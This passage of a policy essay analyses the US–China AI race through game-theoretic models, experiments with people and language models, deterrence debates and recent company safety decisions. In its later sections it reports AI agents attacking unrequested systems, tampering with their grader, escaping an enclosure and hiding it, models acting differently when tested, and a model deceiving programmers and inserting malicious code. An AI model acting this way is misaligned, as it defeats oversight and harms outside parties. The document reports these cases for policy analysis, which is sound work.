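A winner-take-all model also describes the contest poorly because, as Arbel and Tokson argue, it has no finish line. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model a race with no finish line in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. A firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's improves. Safety knowledge advances at a steady pace, more slowly than AI can. While the best AI is ahead of that knowledge, a disaster could end both firms' profits for good.

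They call it pacing when firms slow down so that safety can keep up. If racing carries a constant yearly risk of disaster, both firms are better off pacing together once:

yearly risk ≥ (1 − g) × growth

Here, *g* is the speed of safety progress as a share of the firms' top speed, and growth is how fast both firms' profits rise if they race side by side. If profits grow by about 20 percent a year and safety advances at half the top speed, the threshold is a risk of about 10 percent a year.

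Firms may race even when pacing would leave them all better off. At low risk, they race. At intermediate risk, they may either race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other. At high risk, constant racing is no longer stable, because a firm that got ahead would do better to pause. Pacing is easier to sustain when safety improves faster, and harder when progress is hidden, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival can respond.

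In an earlier model, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm that stops can't start again. If each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, both stop by a certain point. If they find out too slowly, they may race until disaster strikes. Each firm might also suspect that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop. If that suspicion is strong enough, the firms always race to disaster, even if both are sensible.

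This is compatible with the earlier finding that information is dangerous, because the two results concern different kinds of information. In the 2013 model, teams learn how strong their rivals are and then make a single choice, so they can't react to one another. In the 2026 models, they learn what their rivals are doing and can respond. It may therefore help if the United States and China can each see whether the other has paused, even if it would be harmful for each to know exactly how far along the other is.

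Fudenberg and Koh model firms that care only about profit, though they think the results might apply to the United States and China. The results are harder to apply there because both players in the model agree on the size of the risk. In reality, people who think disaster very unlikely and people who expect it disagree mainly about the size of the risk, and according to the model, the first group should race.

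### People playing the race

Since 2020, The Anh Han of Teesside University and various colleagues have modelled AI races as a series of rounds. In each round, a developer chooses to work safely or to work faster but unsafely. In a computer simulation, developers tend to copy whichever strategies earn the most, rather than reasoning perfectly, and the researchers see which strategies spread.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play such a race for money. They recruited participants online and matched them in pairs as rival companies. In each round, both players chose at the same time between Safe, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. Players could see each other's past choices and current position. A race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance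 of ending after the fifth round and after each later one.

Players also earned points in every round:

| Player's choice | Points if the rival chose Safe | Points if the rival chose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Whoever was ahead at the end won another 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared them. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum that differed between groups. In the group with a 60 percent maximum, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30 percent risk.

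The main analysis covers 338 players in 172 pairs, who chose Unsafe 58 percent of the time. The researchers registered two main predictions before collecting data. They expected players to be more careful if the maximum risk was 90 percent instead of 60, but both groups chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time. They also expected players' attitudes to risk, measured by a separate gamble, to predict their choices in the race, but the data did not support this. A third group, which the researchers added later with a maximum risk of 10 percent, chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time.

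The rules may explain why the higher maximum had so little effect. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and one player always chooses Safe. The other needs only one Unsafe step to win the whole prize. Even in the 90 percent group, that step carries only a 10 percent risk of a setback, so the player averages about 99 points, compared with 59 if both always choose Safe. Choosing Unsafe once was therefore worthwhile in every group.

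The clearest other pattern was that players responded to each other. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were roughly twice as high if their rival had just chosen it. This fits other experiments with repeated games, in which people tend to respond to cooperation with cooperation and to selfishness with selfishness.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. In one analysis, each step that a player was ahead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048). It was not significant when the researchers excluded each player's first move (p = 0.113). It also applied only when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. In a simpler analysis that combined all situations, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

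The rules themselves gave trailing players a reason to choose Unsafe. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could collect the extra points from Unsafe at no risk. A country that is behind in AI has no such protection from accidents it causes.

The experiment also left out the main danger in the formal models. A setback harmed only the player who had taken the risks, so nobody had to fear a rival's carelessness, whereas an AI disaster could harm both countries. Players also couldn't talk to each other or make agreements. Governments can do both, and they reach decisions through ministers, officials and advisers who may disagree. They may also be far more hostile to each other than two strangers playing for £2. The finding that people copied their rivals is the most likely to apply to governments, because it doesn't depend on the exact payoffs. If governments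 do the same, one side's visible shortcut could lead the other to take one, even if neither has changed its mind about the risk.

### Language models playing the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the two-player game and compared them with the human players. Fernández Domingos and Han also worked on this study.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
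|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

The seventh model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models. Most of the models kept to a few patterns of play, while the humans varied widely. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe almost as often as the humans did, but it played differently, in that its rival's last move did little to predict its next one.

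When the researchers told a model that its company was run by an executive who was very fond of risk, rather than a very cautious one, its share of Unsafe choices rose by between 50 and 98 percentage points. Among the human players, measured attitudes to risk had almost no connection with how they played.

It is unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested comprehension thoroughly in only one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent. The seven models may well have done better, but a model can make a sensible-looking move without understanding the reason for it.

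The researchers also ran races with three, four and five players, using two small OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. Neither GPT model became steadily less careful as competitors were added, although most of the formal models would suggest that it should. The experiment is a poor test of the formal models, however, because adding players also changed the payoffs.

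In these larger races, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading, which fits the idea that falling behind makes players less careful. When the researchers described its executive as fond of risk, it chose Unsafe more often when leading than when last. One likely reason is that Unsafe moves put a player in the lead, so the leaders include many players who were reckless from the start. Past choices also affected position in the human data, where winners had chosen Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. An experiment that gave some players a head start at random could separate the effect of being behind from the effect of past choices.

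This experiment is a poor guide to how governments would behave, because the models' choices depended heavily on a description of an imaginary executive. For the same reason, a simulation in which language models play the United States and China might mostly reflect the wording of its instructions. The results would matter more directly if officials took advice from such models in a real race, because a model told to put winning first might recommend risks that the officials would not have taken themselves.

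## Whether a protected lead would be used to make AI safer

People who want AI companies to guard their secrets better often say that a secure lead leaves time for safety, while a leak would make the race close. Aschenbrenner makes this argument in *Situational Awareness*. He expects the greatest danger during an intelligence explosion, when AI systems might improve too quickly for people to check each one. The leader might then need to delay for six months, or move a large share of its chips from making AI more capable to making it safe. He thinks a two-year lead would allow this, while a two-month lead would leave "no margin at all". Theft could also let someone less careful win the race. If China stole an AI that could do AI research, it could start its own intelligence explosion and skip the precautions.

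The argument that a protected lead would be used to make AI safer holds only if the leader knows it is ahead, recognises the danger, is willing to stop and has enough time to fix the problem.

### Knowing who is ahead and when to stop

A lead in AI is hard to define. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities a country has to lead in, by how much and for how long. Estimates from July 2026 put China's Kimi K3 one to six months behind, depending on the tests. An official who believes the lead is one month will not think the United States can spare six months to make AI safer.

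Secrecy on both sides would make the estimates worse. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, so two governments may disagree about which of them is stronger. If China hid its best models as carefully as Aschenbrenner wants American companies to hide theirs, Washington would have to guess how good they were. The cautious guess would be that China was level with the United States, which then wouldn't pause even if it was well ahead. A state can reduce this problem by hiding how its systems work while revealing how well they work. Companies on both sides do roughly this when they publish test results, but their unreleased models may be much stronger.

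Developers had a clear warning of danger in 2026, when a group of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program that graded their work. The incident involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The damage was small, but Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the incident had helped convince him that the industry must slow down. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

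Later warnings may be harder to see. Rendall and colleagues note that the best models can often tell when researchers are testing them and sometimes behave differently when they do. If a dangerous model passed its tests this way, the leader would see no reason to stop, so extra time helps only if the leader has tests that can find the problem.

### Being willing to stop

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader spends its whole lead on safety because winning by a larger margin earns nothing extra. A real leader can gain a lot by getting further ahead, including customers, investment and, if Aschenbrenner is right, military power.

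Amodei says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, and that it has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. But he also calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first. His condition for stopping is also demanding, because a company that finds something alarming in its model will usually be unsure how serious it is, which is very different from believing that nobody could build AI safely.

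A single company can't use the country's lead to make AI safer by itself either. If Anthropic paused for six months because China was eight months behind, OpenAI could overtake it long before China did. The government could make all the companies pause, but Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner simply assumed it would want to. They say the Trump administration has announced that it seeks global dominance in AI but has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would do what people want. Trump did show some concern when he signed an accord with six companies in September 2026, but the accord is voluntary.

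Fear of falling behind can also make a government unwilling to use its lead to make AI safer. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They think officials might accept a 10 percent or greater risk of losing control of AI if they thought the alternative was falling behind. Officials who felt that way would want an enormous lead before they gave up any of it.

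### How much time safety needs

Amodei thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to show how a dangerous one would behave. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn from them. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

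Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, disagrees. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress and that the American lead is "nowhere near that long". He doesn't think another year or two of research would be enough to know with high confidence how to make a superintelligence safe, even if AI did much of the research.

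Part of the disagreement is about how much safety is enough. Suppose the risk of disaster is 20 percent and each extra year of safety work halves it. Two years would cut the risk to 5 percent. Reaching 1 percent would take more than four years, and reaching 0.1 percent nearly eight.

They also disagree about how much researchers can learn from today's models. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks Amodei relies too heavily on them, because AI that has automated its own development might soon work quite differently. Greenblatt puts the chance of an AI takeover at perhaps 20 percent even if Anthropic led other companies by three months. He thinks a lead of two or three years, spent well on safety, would substantially reduce the risk, but he doesn't expect that to happen. Nobody can test these views yet, because the systems they concern don't exist.

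The present lead is too short by any of these standards. An eight-month lead would not satisfy even Aschenbrenner, because a six-month delay would cut it to the two months he considers hopeless. Amodei wants developers to slow down together, so that the United States would not have to use up its lead. The lead of 12 to 24 months in Anthropic's hopeful scenario for 2028 might be enough for Amodei, but not for Lifland.

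Postponing a training run may also delay dangerous capabilities by less than the length of the postponement. Lifland estimates that postponing one large run by six weeks, while other research continues, would delay them by only two or three days.

A leader with more chips might not have to stop improving its AI to work on safety. It could use as many chips as its rival to improve its AI and use the rest for safety research. Greenblatt thinks this would help, but less than one might hope if AI were already doing the research. At the growth rates used earlier, a fivefold advantage in compute equals about seven months of progress. If automated research made progress ten times as fast, the same advantage would equal about three weeks.

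### The Manhattan Trap

Even a long and well-guarded lead could be dangerous. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. They assume, as supporters of a race do, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. China would then see an American project as a threat to its survival. If Chinese spies could steal the results, China would keep pace, and the United States would have no lead to use for safety work. If they couldn't, China would have a reason to attack the project before it succeeded. It might launch a cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres, hoping this wouldn't start a nuclear war.

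Katzke and Futerman consider three ways in which the United States might avoid such an attack:

- China might not understand what superintelligence could do. But in that case, they say, the United States would have no reason to race.
- The United States might hide how close it was to success. They think this unlikely, because China could watch its construction, energy use, supply chains and researchers.
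- China might think it could still win. But it would believe this only if the race was close, and then the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to build a lead before China took superintelligence seriously. A government can reasonably prepare for a rival that isn't racing yet, although its preparations may prompt the rival to start.

Katzke and Futerman also argue that gaining a decisive advantage conflicts with developing AI carefully. If AI improved slowly, other countries could keep up, so only very fast progress would give one country complete superiority. Fast progress leaves little time to work out how to control the system, and losing control would be most dangerous with a system that could defeat the strongest armies. Even if control held, the few people in charge would have as much power over other Americans as over China. In a race,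 they would also have built the system quickly and in secret, with no public say in its purpose.

A country might still build superintelligence if it expected its rival to do so. In one example, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own system and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it goes ahead. It would hold back if it could reduce the chance of China building one to below 10 percent.

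This is why Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. They illustrate it with these payoffs, with the American one first:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| United States races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

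Let *p* be the chance that China is holding back. Then holding back is worth 10*p* to the United States, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is the better choice if *p* is more than one in nine. Katzke and Futerman therefore think that a treaty could work even if inspectors couldn't catch every violation.

The result depends on how much a country would gain by racing alone. If that were worth 9 instead of 2, the United States would have to be at least 50 percent sure that China would hold back before holding back itself. If it were worth more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and the United States would race even if it were certain that China would not. Someone who expects America to control superintelligence and use it well might choose a number that high, so choosing the payoffs means assuming much of what the two sides disagree about.

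Aschenbrenner objects to treaties because a state could gain too much by cheating. Cold War agreements left both sides with thousands of nuclear weapons, so a secret programme to build a few more would not have changed much. But if a few months' lead in AI were decisive, a secret programme could give a state a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman reply that the necessary data centres are too large to hide. They accept that this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to do it with far less compute.

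Rendall and colleagues doubt that China would go to war. Its leaders might dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not stop the project, and it is hard to imagine a state attacking a nuclear power over research that seems harmless. But the United States did risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and Rendall and colleagues think an attack would become more likely if one country's AI was visibly improving itself.

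The winner might also gain less than either camp expects. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) say it isn't obvious that the advantage would be decisive. If it wouldn't be, there is less reason to attack, but also less reason to race.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of attack could prevent a race. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and Khoja defend it in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They reason that any great power would try to stop a rival from gaining an unbeatable lead. It would spy on the rival's project, sabotage it if necessary, and attack more severely if the project continued. A government that expected this would avoid the most threatening step, which is to let AI systems develop their successors without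 human help.

MAIM requires each country's projects to remain visible and vulnerable to the other. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states not to protect their projects in ways a rival would see as a drastic escalation. This advice is hard to reconcile with Aschenbrenner's plan to guard data centres like military bases. Security that keeps Chinese spies out would also make an American project harder to watch and sabotage, and China might then decide to attack while it still could.

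Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that a state would know when to sabotage its rival. AI improves gradually, so a government may not be able to tell when its rival has gone too far, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. Sabotage might also fail, since the rival could rebuild its data centres or move the training elsewhere. The threat of sabotage may not be believable either, because in 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might therefore prefer the risk of American superintelligence to the risk of nuclear war.

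Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can work without a precise trigger. American generals have never said exactly which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down the US power grid. This comparison is weak, because attacking a power grid is obviously hostile, while companies already routinely use AI to help build better AI.

Timing is another difficulty. In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute points out that deterrence requires some stage of progress that outsiders can detect and stop in time. He thinks fully automated research could produce superintelligence in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or years.

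Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND make a more basic objection, reported by Hendrycks and Khoja, that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that protecting the project would take time and money, and that ignoring repeated warnings would reveal the state's intentions. These drawbacks might slow a determined government but probably wouldn't stop it. The threat of sabotage would work better if a state that stopped got something in return, such as a promise that its rival would stop too.

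### What secrecy does to safety work

Strict secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find a developer's mistakes. Anthropic has begun giving independent evaluators access much like that of its employees to check its safety practices. Under rules like RAND's ISL5, such evaluators would need security clearance from one country and might see only one compartment of the work. Rendall and colleagues add that secrecy makes it harder for the public to debate the risks.

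Secrecy can also stop safety methods from spreading. Amodei says other companies can adopt such methods once a developer publishes them. Rendall and colleagues want countries to work together on safety even if they agree on nothing else, because whoever builds superintelligence first would then be more likely to know how to make it safe. If China might get there first, the United States has a selfish reason to share what it knows about preventing accidents.

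But some safety methods also make AI more capable. Researchers who wanted AI to follow human wishes helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which also made language models far more useful. Publishing every such method would help a company's rivals catch up, but keeping them all secret might leave those rivals with less reliable systems. Methods for testing whether a model is dangerous are probably easier to share, because they do less to improve the model.

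Secrecy also makes it easier to exaggerate a threat. Khrushchev's boasts about Soviet missiles, for example, made Americans fear a "missile gap". Rendall and colleagues compare the AI industry's warnings about China to past cases in which groups with inside information and a stake in confrontation exaggerated foreign threats. If only the companies and the intelligence agencies know what China can do, few people can correct exaggerated claims.

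### Keeping AI from careless developers

The best safety argument for secrecy is mainly about keeping AI from actors other than China. Aschenbrenner fears that North Korea or Iran could steal the weights of a superintelligence. American officials believe that North Korea has a biological weapons programme but only a "limited ability" to genetically engineer organisms, and stolen AI could remove that limit.

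The more developers there are, the more the outcome depends on the least careful one. A 2020 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues found 72 projects in 37 countries trying to build AGI, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If 20 developers each had an independent 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 33 percent.

This argument supports guarding weights more than insights, since a small group could strip the safeguards from a stolen model but would lack the chips to exploit a stolen training method. But even perfect security would keep only the newest capabilities from careless users, because anyone can download open-weight models that are a few months behind. This delay is still useful if companies use it to fix the weaknesses that the next open model could exploit. It would be much more useful if Chinese companies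 stopped releasing their best weights.

### Whether spying can calm a race

Spying may sometimes make a race safer by showing a country that its rival is less of a threat than it feared. In 1961, American spy satellites helped show that the missile gap did not exist. The United States went on building missiles, but it had one less reason to panic. A Chinese government that could see inside American laboratories might likewise learn that nobody there was about to build a superintelligence.

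A country that can steal a rival's results also has less reason to destroy them. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost all hope of stealing the best models or disrupting their development. Someone who fears a war over AI more than an accident might therefore accept a few leaks.

However, spies could discover that the rival really is close to a breakthrough, and in some race models that knowledge makes both sides less careful. Spying also creates distrust when it is exposed. In 1946, the news that British physicist Alan Nunn May had passed atomic secrets to Moscow may have made an agreement on international control of nuclear weapons less likely.

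Stealing a training method shortens the leader's lead and gives the follower a stronger system, whether or not the follower is ready to handle it. Learning only how capable a rival's models are can reassure or alarm a government, depending on what its spies find. Governments could also share this information openly, for instance by letting each other's experts test their models, which would provide much of the reassurance without revealing the methods.

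## Whether competition with China has led to rushed releases

Showing that competition with China rushed a release requires evidence that the developer shortened or dropped a safety check, that it did so because of competition, and that the competitor it feared was Chinese. The best-known American cases each lack evidence for at least one of these.

| Case | Safety check | Was competition the reason? | Was China the competitor? |
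|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o (2024) and o3 (2025) | Shortened | Reportedly | No, American companies |
| OpenAI's releases after DeepSeek's R1 (2025) | No known change | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals (2025) | Could be relaxed in future | Yes | Not named |
| Anthropic's promise to pause (2026) | Dropped | Partly | Not named |
| US safety reporting rules (2025) | Dropped | Largely | Yes, but no release depended on them |

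### Shortened tests at OpenAI

In 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI's safety team had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date. According to the Wall Street Journal, executives wanted to launch before Google's annual developer conference, which began the day after GPT-4o came out.

The Financial Times also reported in April 2025 that some testers of OpenAI's o3 had less than a week, while GPT-4's testers had six months. The newspaper blamed competitive pressure and named Meta, Google and xAI as the competitors. OpenAI said that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. That may explain part of the change, since a program can ask a model thousands of questions overnight. But one GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some of the model's dangerous abilities were found only after two months.

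The Decoder notes that OpenAI revised its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, shortly after these reports. According to Fortune (2025), the revised rules no longer require testing for a model's ability to spread disinformation and undermine democracy, and make it voluntary instead. There is no evidence linking this change to a competitor.

Competition from China influenced OpenAI's timing in January 2025. After DeepSeek released R1, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. OpenAI released o3-mini within days, but it had said in December that it planned to launch that model around the end of January, so R1 can't have changed the date by much. There is also no report that OpenAI's testers lost time because of R1, as they did with GPT-4o because of competition from Google.

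### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's 2025 framework contains a clause about competitors. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI says, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to:

- confirm that the risks had really changed
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly
- judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
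- keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's

These conditions are weaker than they look. A company can be more protective than a rival that has almost no safeguards and still not be very protective. The condition about overall risk is also weak, because each developer can truthfully say that it adds little to an existing danger. If one reckless release creates a 5 percent risk of disaster and ten other developers each add half a percentage point, together they double the risk.

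The clause applies to any frontier developer, so a Chinese company could trigger it, perhaps by releasing the weights of a model that helps with biological weapons. OpenAI would then have to say publicly that it was relaxing its rules, which would make the effect of Chinese competition unusually easy to see. The framework may soon change. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach, but in August the company said it was preparing a new version.

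Anthropic went further in February 2026 and dropped its commitment to pause if a model's abilities got ahead of its safeguards. The commitment was part of the company's earlier Responsible Scaling Policy, which listed levels of ability and the safeguards each required, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic told Business Insider that the reasons were "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. An executive said it made no sense to make one-sided commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reports.

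In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. He considers blaming competitive pressure alone oversimplified but not wrong.

Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy says that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic gave up its promise because of what competitors might do later, and did not claim that any of them had already forced it to choose.

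The policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all the company's researchers or double the pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will hold back until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment ends if it stops believing that it has a significant lead.
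- If all its competitors at that level can make a strong case for safety, it will delay until it is at least as careful as they are.

Anthropic's commitment to wait while ahead resembles the leader's behavior in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, where the leader takes more precautions when its lead is longer. But the commitment will rarely apply, because American companies are seldom more than a few months apart, as Dario Amodei says, and Anthropic would seldom have clear evidence that no competitor was about to catch up. OpenAI or Google would normally catch up before any Chinese company did, which would release Anthropic from the commitment. The remaining case, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless, is the most likely. The policy requires no delay in that case, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider one.

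Under Anthropic's policy, if the company decides to go ahead with a risky model mainly because other companies' models are just as risky, its board and a separate trust that oversees the company must both approve. Anthropic must also publish a comparison of the model's abilities and safeguards with those of its competitors. This version of the policy, which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December 2026, doesn't mention China.

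### Rules that Washington relaxed because of China

American politicians are much more willing to name China than the companies are in their safety policies. After President Trump revoked Biden's reporting requirements, he ordered officials to change other policies that might hold back AI. Arbel and Tokson say the idea of a race with China is central to this deregulation. They quote Vice President Vance's worry that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", and Senator Ted Cruz's argument that the country must beat China through innovation instead of European-style rules.

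Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth came closest to recommending rushed deployment. When he ordered the armed forces to build AI into a range of military systems, he said that speed wins and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means that a system does what people want. His statement is good evidence that a senior official would accept less safety to win a military race, but it doesn't show that anyone skipped a test on any particular system.

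It is hard to trace a rushed release to the withdrawn rules either. Biden's order made developers give the government their safety test results, but it did not stop them from releasing a model that did badly. A company that no longer has to report may become less careful. However, GPT-4o, one of the OpenAI models whose testing was reportedly hurried, came out while the order was in force.

The argument about China has also failed to block some AI rules. In 2025, lobbyists and advertisements used it to support a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but the Senate rejected the ban 99 to 1. California then passed a law on the most capable models, and OpenAI's May 2026 governance framework lists that law among the rules the company has to meet.

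The Trump administration has slowed at least one release. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that in June 2026 the administration asked OpenAI to introduce GPT-5.6 in stages, with customers approved one at a time, because of security concerns. A government that cared only about staying ahead of China would have had little reason to do this. But the administration might have wanted to keep a dangerous tool away from Chinese hackers, in which case the rivalry was a reason for caution.

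### Models that companies held back

The strongest evidence against a general rush comes from the second half of 2026. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced tighter safeguards. It cited the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems, and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyberattack ability in OpenAI's framework. The company had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

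It also expanded its monitoring of models during research. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they must stop the process that caused it. OpenAI estimates that monitored work takes about 20 percent more compute. If it monitored everything, this would delay progress by three to four weeks at the growth rate used earlier, with effective compute growing 15-fold a year. That delay would matter in a race where companies are a few months apart, but it would be far from ruinous.

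The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* describes the Hugging Face incident as one in which agents broke out of a closed environment and hid what they were doing. Its account does not mention a deadline, and it refers readers to an investigation by the non-profits METR and Redwood Research. Haste may have contributed, since a company in less of a hurry might have built a stronger enclosure first, but this is a guess.

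In late September, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) says the model scored poorly in alignment tests, deceived people more than earlier models and was more inclined to exceed its instructions.

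Withholding the model hurt OpenAI commercially. The decision became public the day before the company's annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. OpenAI had tested the model and withheld it because it failed, which shows that competition does not always override caution.

But OpenAI's caution was uneven. It had already released GPT-6 Astra, which had a problem much like the one that made the company hold back its next model. Jackson points out that Astra was on sale when the UK's AI Security Institute published worrying results for it. In simulations, Astra made unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. It also invented false identities to deceive programmers and slipped malicious code into shared software. It often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, though it also attacked targets that it had described as real.

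Anthropic announced on 30 November that it was delaying the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, and that it would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by then. Amodei presented the decision as a first step towards rules that he wants for the whole industry. He said publicly that no incident had caused it, Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If American companies are six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, as he estimates, a six-week delay equals between an eighth and a quarter of the lead. But Eli Lifland estimates that such a pause would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, which suggests that Anthropic gave up much less than that.

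Anthropic had also moved dozens of engineers from building models to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were about to follow, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The company will test a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help develop the next one. Amodei thinks the law should require perhaps 60 to 90 days, which suggests that the company wants a longer wait for everyone than it will adopt alone. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

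Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, and some estimates then put China only a month or two behind. The two leading companies slowed down in the following months, which is evidence against the idea that a smaller lead over China makes American developers less careful. A frightening incident that same summer probably influenced them more than the Chinese model did. Their slowdown is consistent with the race models, since developers who learn that the danger is greater than they thought have more to lose by hurrying.

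### Pressure that would exist without China

American AI companies would have strong reasons to hurry even if China had no AI industry. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists competition at home, competition abroad and the wish for profit as separate obstacles to a slowdown. The White House's desire to keep an edge over China is another. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars. The Council on Foreign Relations describes the two companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, and says the same of Google and xAI.

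Arbel and Tokson suggest that talk of a race may put real pressure on companies or may give them "a convenient alibi" for neglecting safety. A company under real pressure from China would speed up when Chinese models improved and ease off when they fell behind. One using China as an alibi would mention it just as often whatever Chinese developers did. OpenAI's response to DeepSeek in January 2025 looks like a reaction to real pressure, but the slowdown after Kimi K3 doesn't. The industry's warnings about China, which began long before Chinese models were good, look more like an alibi.

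Competition can also reward safety. Amodei says many recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such messages, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers sometimes have the same effect. Amodei has an obvious interest in saying this, but it is plausible, because there are few top researchers, and banks and hospitals do not want software that deceives them. He also accepts that competition can lower standards.

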